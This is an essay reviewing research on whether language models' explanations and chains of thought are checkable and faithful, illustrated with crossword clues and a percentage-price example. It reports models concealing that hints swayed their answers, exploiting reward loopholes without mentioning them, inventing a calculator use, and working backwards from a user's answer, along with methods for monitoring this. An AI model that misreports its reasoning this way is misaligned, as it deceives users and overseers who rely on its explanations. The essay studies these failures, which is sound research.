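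All eleven models' final answers were more accurate than their first answers, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max, the most accurate overall, corrected 23% of its wrong first answers and changed only 6% of its right ones to wrong ones. These results are compatible with d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's earlier study, which compared chains of thought that contained a change with chains that didn't, whereas Guo and colleagues compared first and final answers within the same chain. A model may reconsider mostly on problems it is likely to get wrong and still be more accurate for having done so.

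Each model also lost between 8% and 60% of the improvements it had made while exploring alternatives as its reasoning continued. Guo and colleagues measured this by scoring the reasoning at each stage on whether the model had the right answer, had found the relevant evidence, and had an answer that fitted that evidence.

Guo and colleagues then looked at 60 cases in which Qwen 3.7 Plus had a wrong answer and had noticed that something didn't fit. When it continued from its earlier reasoning, it kept the wrong answer 57% of the time. When they removed that reasoning, so that it returned to the puzzle rather like a solver after a break, it kept the wrong answer only 25% of the time. But it reached the right answer in only 18% of cases, up from 10%. They also had it make three fresh attempts at each puzzle and choose among the results. The results included the right answer in 16 of the 60 cases,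 and the model chose it in 10 but failed to recognise it in the other six.

Models often go on writing after they reach an answer, and this later text can look like confirmation. *First Try Matters* (2025), a study of eight models on five sets of maths problems, found that this later text mostly agreed with the first answer and rarely changed it. That could mean the checking was superficial, but a careful checker would also change very little if the first answers were mostly right. Stopping the models soon after they had a candidate answer shortened their reasoning by about a quarter but reduced accuracy by less than 3%.

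All of these studies rely on what the models wrote. As d'Aliberti and Ribeiro point out, a model could change its approach without writing anything to show it, just as answers often come to people in ways they can't describe.

An answer found by insight is no harder to justify than one found by deduction. Suppose one solver gets TEARING by trying the 24 orders that end in ING, and another thinks of it while out for a walk. When asked why it is right, both can give the same explanation by pointing to the definition and the anagram. The second solver would mislead us only by claiming to have found the answer through that explanation.

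## What the rules ask of a model's explanation, and what they leave out

Suppose three models answer this question: "A shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. How does the final price compare with the original?"

One answer shows the working: "Start at £100. A 20% rise adds £20 and makes £120. A 20% cut then takes off £24 and leaves £96, so the final price is 4% lower than the original." Another cancels the percentages: "The price went up 20% and down 20%. The changes cancel, so the price is back where it started." The last explains the result in words, without the calculation: "The final price is 4% lower than the original. The cut came off a higher price, so it took away more than the rise had added."

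The worked answer and the story both reach the right figure, but a reader who has only one of the three replies can't compare it with the others. Ximenes wrote his rules for crossword setters, but most of them also apply to explanations of arithmetic, and they are enough to distinguish the three replies.

### The rules applied to a derivation

A clue's definition must identify the answer precisely, and a derivation's claim must be just as exact. "4% lower" is incomplete without the price used for comparison, because £96 is 4% below £100 but 20% below £120. "The price changes slightly" would be true, but it would fit too many results, just as the clue "Close (6)" fits too many six-letter answers.

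Every step in a derivation needs a rule that the reader can look up, just as every operation in a clue needs an indicator. The worked answer uses only addition, subtraction and the meaning of "per cent". If the model had written just "100, 120, 96", the reader would have had to supply the operations, much as "The orchestra pulls a heavy weight" leaves the solver to supply the anagram. Most adults could work out the operations, so the short version might be fair to them but unfair to a ten-year-old.

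Even the worked answer has a small gap. Strictly, it shows only what happens to something that costs £100, which is an example of a price, as a potato is an example of a tuber. For any original price P, the rise makes it 1.2P and the cut leaves 0.8 × 1.2P, which is 0.96P. Starting from £100 is a familiar shorthand for this, and a reader who knows that percentages scale with the price will accept it.

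The cancelling answer fails because "20%" does double duty, like the "be" in "Can the station be altered?" It stands for £20 in the rise and £24 in the cut, but the model treats them as the same amount. The error is obvious when the changes are written as "up £20 and down £24". A rise by a fraction x followed by a cut by x multiplies the price by (1 + x)(1 − x), or 1 − x². The loss is 4% when x is 20% and 25% when x is 50%, but only 0.01% when x is 1%, so people can make the mistake with small changes without noticing.

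Shoppers make this mistake. In *When Two Plus Two Is Not Equal to Four*, Chen and Rao (2007) predicted that consumers would treat a series of percentage changes as if they were whole numbers. They identified the error in one study and demonstrated it in a real shop in another. A model trained on human writing could easily learn it too.

Ximenes complained that solvers see how the HARDY clue works only once they have the answer. This complaint needs more adjustment to apply to a model's explanation. A solver is looking for an answer, but the reader of an explanation already has one, so it doesn't matter whether the reader would have thought of the next step. Mathematicians often introduce a quantity whose purpose becomes clear only at the end of a proof, and this doesn't weaken the proof.

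A step is a problem when the reader's only reason to accept it is the answer. Suppose a model wrote, "Up 20 and down 20 makes 0, and the correction for compounding is 4, so the price is 4% lower." Such a correction exists, but the reader can't tell that it is 4 without working out the answer first.

Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku taking a step of this kind. A user asked it to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which looks like a reason to believe the answer is 4, since 5 times 0.8 is 4. When the researchers traced the model's computation, they found that it had got the 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer.

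To apply Azed's "nothing else" to an explanation, a reader looks for missing steps and unnecessary ones. The story is missing a step, because each of its sentences is true but no calculation in it produces the 4. An unnecessary step might be a remark that shops often raise prices before a sale. Unnecessary words do more harm in a long explanation than in a clue, because the reader has to check each sentence or decide to ignore it, and a page of true but irrelevant remarks can make a weak derivation look thorough.

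A chain of thought with several false starts would also break this rule. But the false starts may be part of how the model reached its answer, so deleting them could improve the text as a derivation while making it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning.

### The rival-answer test

Ximenes looked up "close" to see what else the clue would fit, and found eight other six-letter words. We can check a derivation in the same way, by asking whether someone could write an equally good one for a wrong answer. We call this the rival-answer test. If someone could, the derivation gives the reader no good reason to prefer its answer, however convincing it sounds.

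The story fails because the explanation would be just as true and persuasive if "4%" were "2%" or "10%". It does give a good reason why the price can't be back where it started, so it supports "lower" but not "4% lower". In the worked answer, changing £96 to £98 would make at least one step wrong.

A reader can use the test without knowing the right answer. If two equally good derivations lead to answers that can't both be right, at least one answer is wrong, and the reader can't tell which from the quality of the derivations. The test is less reliable when the reader finds no rival derivation. In arithmetic, the rules exclude rivals, but with a legal or medical argument, the reader may not have looked hard enough. For cryptic clues, a program can do some of the searching.

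Explanations that sound good but reason badly are common. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models problems from a graduate economics exam. When the researchers asked for explanations, they judged 86% of the responses coherent but only 58% correct in their reasoning. After they added a red herring to each problem, correct reasoning fell to 46% but coherence only to 85%, so a reader who judged by coherence would barely have noticed the decline in reasoning.

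Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran something close to the rival-answer test on people. They recruited high-school graduates and showed each one eight hard maths, physics and chemistry problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems. The researchers divided them into five groups of 25 and varied what each group saw with the answers.

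Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation arguing that the answer was correct accepted 74% and 58%. Those who saw arguments both for and against it accepted 68% and 47%, the lowest rate for wrong answers among the three groups. An argument against an answer gets the reader to consider that the answer might be wrong, though it isn't a full derivation of a rival.

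The result is only suggestive, because each group judged about a hundred wrong answers, and even the gap between 58% and 47% could be chance. A fourth group read the model's own chain of thought and did as well overall as those who saw both sides. They accepted more of the wrong answers (54%) but also more of the right ones (75%).

### The setter works backwards

These tests concern only the text and the answer. They don't require the author to have reached the answer by the steps shown in the text, and setters rarely do.

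In one chapter of his book, Ximenes describes writing the clues for a puzzle that appeared in November 1963. He starts with a nearly finished grid and works through the answers in order, which takes about six hours. For LARDOON, a strip of bacon, he considers putting 'ARD inside LOON and wonders about using "rasher". Then he notices that the letters also spell ORLANDO. After nearly a quarter of an hour he settles on the clue "Bacon's version of Orlando Furioso".

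He has more trouble with BEDLAM. His first idea is "Place for cuckoo — nest to line", in which "nest" would give BED and "to line" would give LAM. He drops the clue when he can't find "beat" as a meaning of "line". He settles on "Uproar: that means a bottom to thrash", in which "a bottom" gives BED, as in a river bed, and "to thrash" gives LAM.

Ximenes started with BEDLAM and then searched for reasons that would lead to it, so the clue is a post-hoc explanation. It is still good evidence that the answer is BEDLAM, because a solver with a dictionary can confirm all three meanings. Ximenes could search however he liked, but he couldn't invent a meaning for "line".

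A model may also settle on an answer, such as "4% lower", before it writes out the steps from £100 to £120 to £96. The derivation is as good as if it had come first.

1. A derivation supports its answer if its premises are true and each step follows by rules that the reader accepts.
2. The reader can test this from the text and public facts, without knowing how the author came to write it.
3. So a derivation that passes supports its answer, whether the author used it or composed it afterwards.
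4. A model can write the same derivation in either case.
5. So when a derivation passes, it doesn't follow that the model used it.

Someone might dispute the fourth premise for hard problems. A model can add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, so its explanation need not match how it got the answer. But if a problem takes forty steps and the model never gets it right without writing them out, the written steps probably help produce the answer. A correct derivation is then evidence, though not proof, that the model used it, since the model could still have skipped some steps or reached them another way.

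An explanation can also be accurate when the reasoning it describes is wrong. If a model actually cancels the two percentages and says so, it has described its method accurately, but the method is wrong.

The argument involves two separate properties, checkability and faithfulness. A derivation is checkable if a reader can test every step by public rules, without knowing what the author intended. A checkable derivation can still fail that test, as the cancelling answer does once the reader asks what each 20% is a percentage of. An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. An explanation can have both properties, either one alone, or neither, and the price example can illustrate all four cases.

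| | Faithful | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Checkable** | The model calculates £120 and then £96, and writes those steps. | The model has met the problem so often in training that it produces "4% lower" directly, then writes the £120 and £96 steps as its method. |
| **Not checkable** | The model produces "4% lower" directly and writes that it recognised a familiar problem. | The model produces "4% lower" directly and gives the story about the higher price as its method. |

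When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, its chain of thought used the square root of 64, and Lindsey and colleagues found that its computation did too. That explanation was checkable and, as far as their method could show, faithful. The same model also gave a checkable explanation of how it added 36 and 59, saying that it carried the 1, but that explanation was not faithful.

An explanation can be faithful but not practically checkable. A large linear model, for example, multiplies each of its inputs by a number and adds up the results. A printout of all those numbers would describe exactly how the model reached a decision, but nobody could use the printout to tell whether the decision was right.

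In the remaining case, the cosine problem without an answer suggested by the user, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers saw no sign of a real calculation, though they couldn't rule out one that their method had missed. A reader could check the cosine with a calculator, but the explanation wouldn't help.

Philosophers draw a similar distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* separates having a good reason for a belief from holding the belief for that reason. On most accounts, according to the entry, the reason must in some way cause the belief.

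In an example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a lawyer follows a sound argument that his client is innocent but can't bring himself to believe it. He becomes convinced only after a tarot reading points to the same conclusion, yet in public he defends the client with the sound argument. Lehrer held that the lawyer knows his client is innocent, which is surprising given where his belief came from. The jury needn't settle whether he knows, because the argument is equally good whatever convinced him, but anyone thinking of asking him about another case should care a great deal about how he came to his belief.

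### Why a reader can't judge faithfulness by reading

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that even a careful reader can't spot an unfaithful explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. They separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. So when researchers ask people to rate explanations, the ratings measure plausibility.

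Palod and colleagues asked participants after each problem whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes most often for the one-sided explanations, 83% of the time, compared with 57% for the chains of thought. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations, after the first model had already answered.

An explanation can also be plausible without being checkable. The story about the higher price is plausible, but it gives the reader no way to check the 4%. A long proof may be checkable line by line but convince hardly anyone who glances at it. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg treat plausibility as an aim of whoever gives the explanation rather than a quality of the explanation itself, and consider pursuing it in AI explanations an ethical issue.

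Models can write as if they were explaining themselves. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six recent models to guess which answer a seventeen-year-old had written, then revealed the truth and asked them to explain their reasoning. One model opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. A polite opening doesn't make an explanation unfaithful, but it has little to do with how the model made its guess. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a readout of the process behind the judgement.

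Even a faithful explanation leaves out most of the process. A model that calculates £120 and then £96 also carries out billions of smaller operations that nobody would want to read. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to ask instead whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful in practice, which depends on what the reader wants to do with it.

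### Trusting one answer

Someone who only wants to know the final price can ignore how the model found it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes this argument about AI advice in general. It argues that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer, and that faithfulness matters less for a single decision, so even a justification written afterwards can help.

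The main example is a maze. If an AI says there is a way through, the person can't confirm this without solving the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person only has to follow it. A bad path doesn't prove that there is no way through, because another path might work. In the same way, a reader who finds a flaw in the explanation of the price hasn't shown that "4% lower" is wrong.

Fok and Weld then change the maze so that it has three exits and the AI says which is nearest. A path to that exit is no longer enough to verify the answer, since another exit might be closer. They predict, but didn't test, that people would benefit if the AI drew the shortest path to each exit. This is the rival-answer test again, because the person needs to compare the alternatives.

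Fok and Weld collected published results from 29 tasks in which people made decisions with an AI's help, and looked for cases in which the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In five tasks the explanation let people verify the answer, and the team did better in all five. In the other 24 the explanation didn't let people verify the answer, and the team did better in only three. In those three, people did equally well with just the AI's answer and its level of confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld knew how the studies had turned out when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

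A more recent experiment, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea directly by asking 162 people to judge an AI's answers to questions about three science articles. About 70% of the answers were right. One group could read the full article, another saw the three passages most relevant to the answer, and the third saw a model's justification of the answer. Participants thought this model was checking the answers, but the researchers had instructed it to justify every answer, right or wrong. It still sometimes objected to a wrong one.

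People with the passages accepted 65% of the answers, people with the article accepted 72%, and people with the justifications accepted 87%. Overall accuracy was similar, between 81% and 86%, because people with the justifications accepted nearly all the correct answers. Judging from these figures, they also accepted about 60% of the wrong ones, compared with roughly 26% for people with the article and 19% for people with the passages. People took 25 seconds an answer with the justifications and 46 with the article. The passages were also faster than the article, and people using them could still catch errors. A review from the same year, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), similarly separates cues that make an answer easier to verify from cues that make it look more authoritative or complete.

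Whether an explanation can be checked depends on the reader as well as the text. Fok and Weld borrow conditions from psychologists who studied how one member of a group can demonstrate an answer to the rest. The group must share a system of words or mathematics and have enough information to reach the solution within it. Those who can't solve the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the person who has solved it needs the ability, motivation and time to show them. Crossword solvers meet these conditions when they know the conventions and the clue is fair. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who mostly couldn't verify the answers, so we can't expect even a sound derivation to have helped them much.

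### Predicting the next answer

Suppose the reader wants to let the model price a whole catalogue. The next item goes up 35% and then down 15%, which leaves it 14.75% more expensive than at the start. A model that calculates each step should get this right, but one that has only memorised the answer for 20% may not, even if it wrote the same derivation the first time. The reader was right to trust the first answer after checking its derivation, but could learn little from that derivation about how the model would price the next item.

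A faithful account of a bad method would be more useful here. If a model really cancels equal percentages and its explanation includes that step, the reader can predict that it will answer "no change" for a 50% rise followed by a 50% cut, when the real result is a 25% loss. The explanation doesn't support any of the model's answers, but the reader can use it to tell which ones to distrust.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose defining a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it was following the principle of not taking active measures. The numbers were equal and the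 choice followed from the principle, but when the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model swerved. Anyone who had relied on its explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

Self-explanations can still help with prediction. Across 18 models, they removed 11% to 37% of the errors that other models made when predicting the explaining model's behaviour.

Sometimes nobody can check an answer when it is needed. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. No derivation can prove what the defendant will do, but the judge may still need to know what the prediction relied on, since some grounds would be unlawful or unfair. They say a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge would believe it. The judge has to answer for the grounds of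 the decision, so a faithful explanation matters even if it makes the prediction no more accurate. Fok and Weld call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to decision-making, but they are asking whether an explanation makes decisions more accurate.

A reader can check the worked answer by hand, but finding out whether the model used it requires an experiment on the model. Nobody can directly observe the whole process that produced the answer, so researchers rely on indirect measures, each with its own assumptions. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that conclusions drawn from these measures can vary between tasks or models, and describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

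## Experiments on whether models reason the way they say

To test whether a model used the derivation it wrote, researchers change the question, the written reasoning, or the numbers inside the model while it runs, and see what happens to the answer. The results matter because many people already rely on chains of thought (CoT) to explain what a model is doing. In *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers from the previous year that built chains of thought into a model or dataset, and estimated that 244 of them also treated the text as a way to interpret the model.

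In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added irrelevant features to questions, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these features swayed models' answers on several tasks, but that the models' explanations never mentioned them. Even *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a 2024 critique of this research, accepts that the result rules out the simplest picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

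Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning instead, cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it, and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. If it did, the model probably hadn't needed the text. The text mattered much more on some tasks than on others. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that in the one family of models Lanham's team compared, a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than smaller and larger models did.

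*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) points out that a model can score badly on this test just by being good at the questions. Suppose a model can answer an easy question without writing anything down, and someone plants a mistake in its reasoning. If the model still gives the right answer, the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful, even though most users will be pleased with the result.

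Chen, Benton and colleagues returned to hints in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), this time using models trained to reason at length before they answer. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the answer. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, and the chains of thought that left it out tended to be longer. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a high score. The models learned to exploit it, but on most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

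### The hint test on twelve more models

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models from nine developers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Young counted a hint as having influenced the model if the model switched to the hinted answer.

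The five hints that used words, rather than just reordering the options, influenced the models 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 69.7% of the chains of thought in these cases acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and Young found that a model's size barely predicted its rate.

Young also tried a looser method, which accepted any chain of thought containing certain phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and sent only the rest to a panel of three models. This raised the overall rate to 82.6%, but the effect varied widely between hints.

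| Hint | Times it changed the answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by the looser method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
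| The answer came from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The methods disagree most about hints that give a professor's opinion. A model might mention the opinion and then argue for the answer on other grounds, as if it would have chosen that answer anyway. The looser method would count this as acknowledging the hint, but a strict judge might not, so a faithfulness rate means little unless we know what counted as an acknowledgement. Young reported a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the developer may have updated the model in between.

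People who read only the final answer will miss most of these acknowledgements. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Young calls this suppression, though a model that had learned to keep its final answers short would show the same gap.

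### Whether the hints are too easy

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, thinks hint tests give too gloomy a picture. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) points out that a model can take in "the answer is B" without writing anything, so there is no strong reason to expect the hint to appear in its written reasoning. A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* made a similar objection, explaining that their hopes for chains of thought rested on reasoning too long for a model to do without writing, such as working out how to deceive its developers.

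METR used 131 clues of varying difficulty to test whether models reason the way they say. One clue gives the answer 4,056 as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of dummy Latin, so a model has to count the line's 54 characters and add them to 4,002. METR measured how well each model could decode each clue without any written reasoning, and attached the clues to maths problems that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, which are hard to guess, so a model that got one right when given the clue had almost certainly used it.

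METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, all of which could decode the simple hints from Anthropic's earlier tests without writing out their steps. It then examined 21,272 responses to clues that the models could decode only by writing. In three of these responses, the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

METR got this impressive number using a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In one of its invented examples, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful because the model writes out every step, even though the story about the dream is false. Models were unreliable even on hard clues when METR required them to acknowledge the clue. METR also had to use what it calls a rather unnatural prompt, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored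 many clues more than 85% of the time.

Still, when METR gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the response but not the clue, o3 could usually tell whether the solver had used one. It correctly flagged 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. A reader may therefore be able to tell that a model got its answer from another source even when its explanation doesn't mention one.

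Hint tests also provide little evidence about whether a derivation is valid. If someone tells a model the shop's final price, the steps from £100 to £120 to £96 support the answer just as well whether or not the model mentions the hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles with hints. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Its reasoning was a very incomplete record of how it solved the puzzles, but someone who only wanted to check a solution wouldn't have needed to know about the hint.

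Young's hints, by contrast, always pointed to a wrong answer. Except where the answer key is mistaken, any argument for such an answer must contain a false premise or a bad step. So the model may have hidden where the answer came from, but it can't have given a sound argument for it.

### Which steps change the answer

In a hint test, a whole chain of thought passes or fails. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, instead measured how much each step changes the chance that the model will reach its final answer. They stop a response just before a step and have the model finish it 50 times. The share of these continuations that end in the original answer is an estimate of V(s), where s stands for the question and everything the model has written so far. They do the same from just after the step, called a, to estimate Q(s, a). The difference is the step's advantage:

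A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the step made the final answer more likely, and a negative one that it made it less likely.

In one response to a geometry problem, two self-checks that both looked routine had different effects on the chance of the final answer. The model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and said it would check again. This check did not change the chance, so its advantage was 0. Later the model wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". That check uncovered a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

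Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they could be at least 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In their main test, which used maths solutions from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, only about 2% of steps qualified.

They then asked other models to find the consequential steps by reading. Fifty continuations give only a rough estimate, so even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with the labels. To estimate the highest possible score, the researchers used half of the continuations to predict the labels from the other half. On problems from the same sources as the training data, the best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, reached about a ninth of that score.

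Training helped the judges, but mostly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. When the stronger trained judges picked the 0.5% of steps they considered most important, 55% to 60% of their choices in wrong solutions were consequential, which is about as high as the noise allows. In correct solutions, only 8% to 16% were, though the noise would have allowed 72%. Wrong solutions may have been easier partly because the small model often made up an answer at the very end, and a judge can learn to look there.

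A model may use a step that has no advantage, because advantage measures how much a step changes what the model was already likely to do. If a model always gets the shop question right, all 50 continuations will end in "4% lower" whether they start before or after the £120. The £120 then has an advantage of zero, even if the model uses it to calculate the £96. Du and colleagues make the same point about evaluating a logical expression, where a step can be necessary and still score zero.

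Du and colleagues also found that when the small model used its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at greater length, the share of responses that were likely to be right from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that these problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". That doesn't follow, because the continuations also contain reasoning. The result could equally mean that the model now reliably works out the answer as it writes.

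They also combined their measure with a hint test. The small model read 100 accounts of people's behaviour and judged whether the person was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. With a hint that the person was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. In their example, the outcome was almost certain before the model wrote anything, so even a step that mentioned the hint would have changed nothing.

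### Answers settled before the reasoning begins

Cox and colleagues looked for a model's answer in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, before it had written any reasoning. They gave five small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions on four topics. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the activations at the final colon. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no", which gave a direction running from "no" to "yes". For each new question, they measured how closely the activations pointed in that direction.

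They scored these predictions by the chance that a question the model would answer "yes" ranked above one it would answer "no". Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Every model's score was about 0.99 or higher on questions about anachronisms and acceptable behaviour. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on whether a sentence about sport was plausible. They were lowest on logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88, and chains of thought also helped most overall on that task. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 65% of the deduction questions right without a chain of thought and 90% with one. The models apparently did some of their reasoning on deduction questions as they wrote.

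Cox and colleagues also steered the models to test whether the activations help to cause the answer, since being able to predict an answer from them doesn't show this. While a model was writing, they kept adding a multiple of the yes-or-no direction to its activations. This changed the model's answers more often than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction did.

The reasoning also changed. When asked about a sentence involving the footballer Lionel Messi, one model gave a true premise and the right answer. After steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Some responses had both faults.

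A reader checking the reasoning could catch either fault, by looking up Messi or by noticing the gap in the argument. Cox and colleagues were steering the models towards wrong answers, and reasoning that reaches a wrong answer must contain a false premise or an invalid step. But when a model settles in advance on the right answer, its derivation may have no faults.

Cox and colleagues acknowledge that in their steering experiment they were still steering the model when it wrote its final answer, so they may have influenced that answer directly instead of changing an earlier decision. They also had little success steering a model trained to reason at length.

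A model can reach an answer early and still change it later. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, no more than 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, even though the models didn't need a chain of thought for those questions.

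In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between easy and hard questions in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the researchers could read the final answer from the activations long before a monitor could tell it from the text, and the models went on writing as if they were still deciding. On difficult, multistep science questions, the models seemed to be working the answer out.

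Their study also found that models wrote something like "Wait" and changed course almost only in responses where the activations showed a large shift in the answer the model favoured, so these changes probably weren't just for show. Stopping a model once its answer had settled cut the text by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

### Reasoning written backwards from an answer

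Some developers have a model write reasoning the way a setter writes a clue, starting from the answer. They have plenty of questions with good answers but few with worked reasoning, so they show a model the question and the answer, ask it to write the steps in between, and train another model on the result. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied how strongly the answer shapes such reasoning.

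They measured its influence in three ways:

- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the reasoning.
- Trajectory anchoring is how much more certain the model is about each next word when it can see the answer.
- Probabilistic anchoring is how much easier the answer is to predict after reading the reasoning.

To try to fix this, the researchers told the model not to reveal the answer until the end. On their adjusted scales, this reduced lexical anchoring slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5. The model used fewer of the answer's words but relied on the answer more. Peng and colleagues compare this to being told not to think of a white bear, since a model may have to keep track of the answer to avoid it. This explanation is a guess, and the increase in trajectory anchoring is modest.

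A more successful method was to have the model first write an outline that named each step without its result, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". Trajectory anchoring fell to 33.3 and lexical anchoring to 30.3, although the model could see the answer throughout.

Training on backward reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the problems from AIME 2025, an American maths competition, from 70% to 33.3%. Part of the drop probably came from the training questions, which included little maths of that kind. The comparison with the outline method is fairer because it used the same questions. After training on a refined version of that method, the model scored 44.2%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the difference is about three problems, but the refined method also did better on the other tests.

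Starting with the answer didn't make Ximenes's clue for BEDLAM any worse. But a beginner who studied only setters' explanations would learn how to justify answers and little about how to find them. A model trained on reasoning worked backward from known answers has the same problem, since it won't have the answer when someone asks it a new question.

### Comparing the explanation with the computation

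The most direct test is to trace what the model computes and compare that with its explanation. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found two parallel calculations, whereas the model's explanation described carrying the 1. This test doesn't require planting a hint or inferring the model's reasoning from its behaviour. But researchers have to trace each case separately, so they can't yet use it to measure how often explanations are wrong.

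Wang, He and colleagues tried to automate the comparison in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (October 2026). Their system, VERITAS, translates a model's activations into the words they make the model more likely to write. The researchers looked for which of these words distinguished faithful from unfaithful chains of thought for the same questions. "Text", "provided" and "assess" were among those that went with faithful reasoning. A simple classifier then used these patterns to sort new examples.

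VERITAS's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful examples, was about 75% using activations from one model and 74% using another. Guessing would give 50%, and the best of the other methods reached 66% and 64%. Models that judged the text by reading it did little better than chance, though they were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. VERITAS did best on a set of hint tests, at 85% and 88%, and worst on biomedical questions, at 64% and 62%.

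However, the system usually examined a different model from the one that had written the reasoning. Wang and colleagues fed the chains of thought to Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B and recorded that model's activations. Differences between those activations may reveal something about the text, but they can't directly show what happened inside the model that wrote it.

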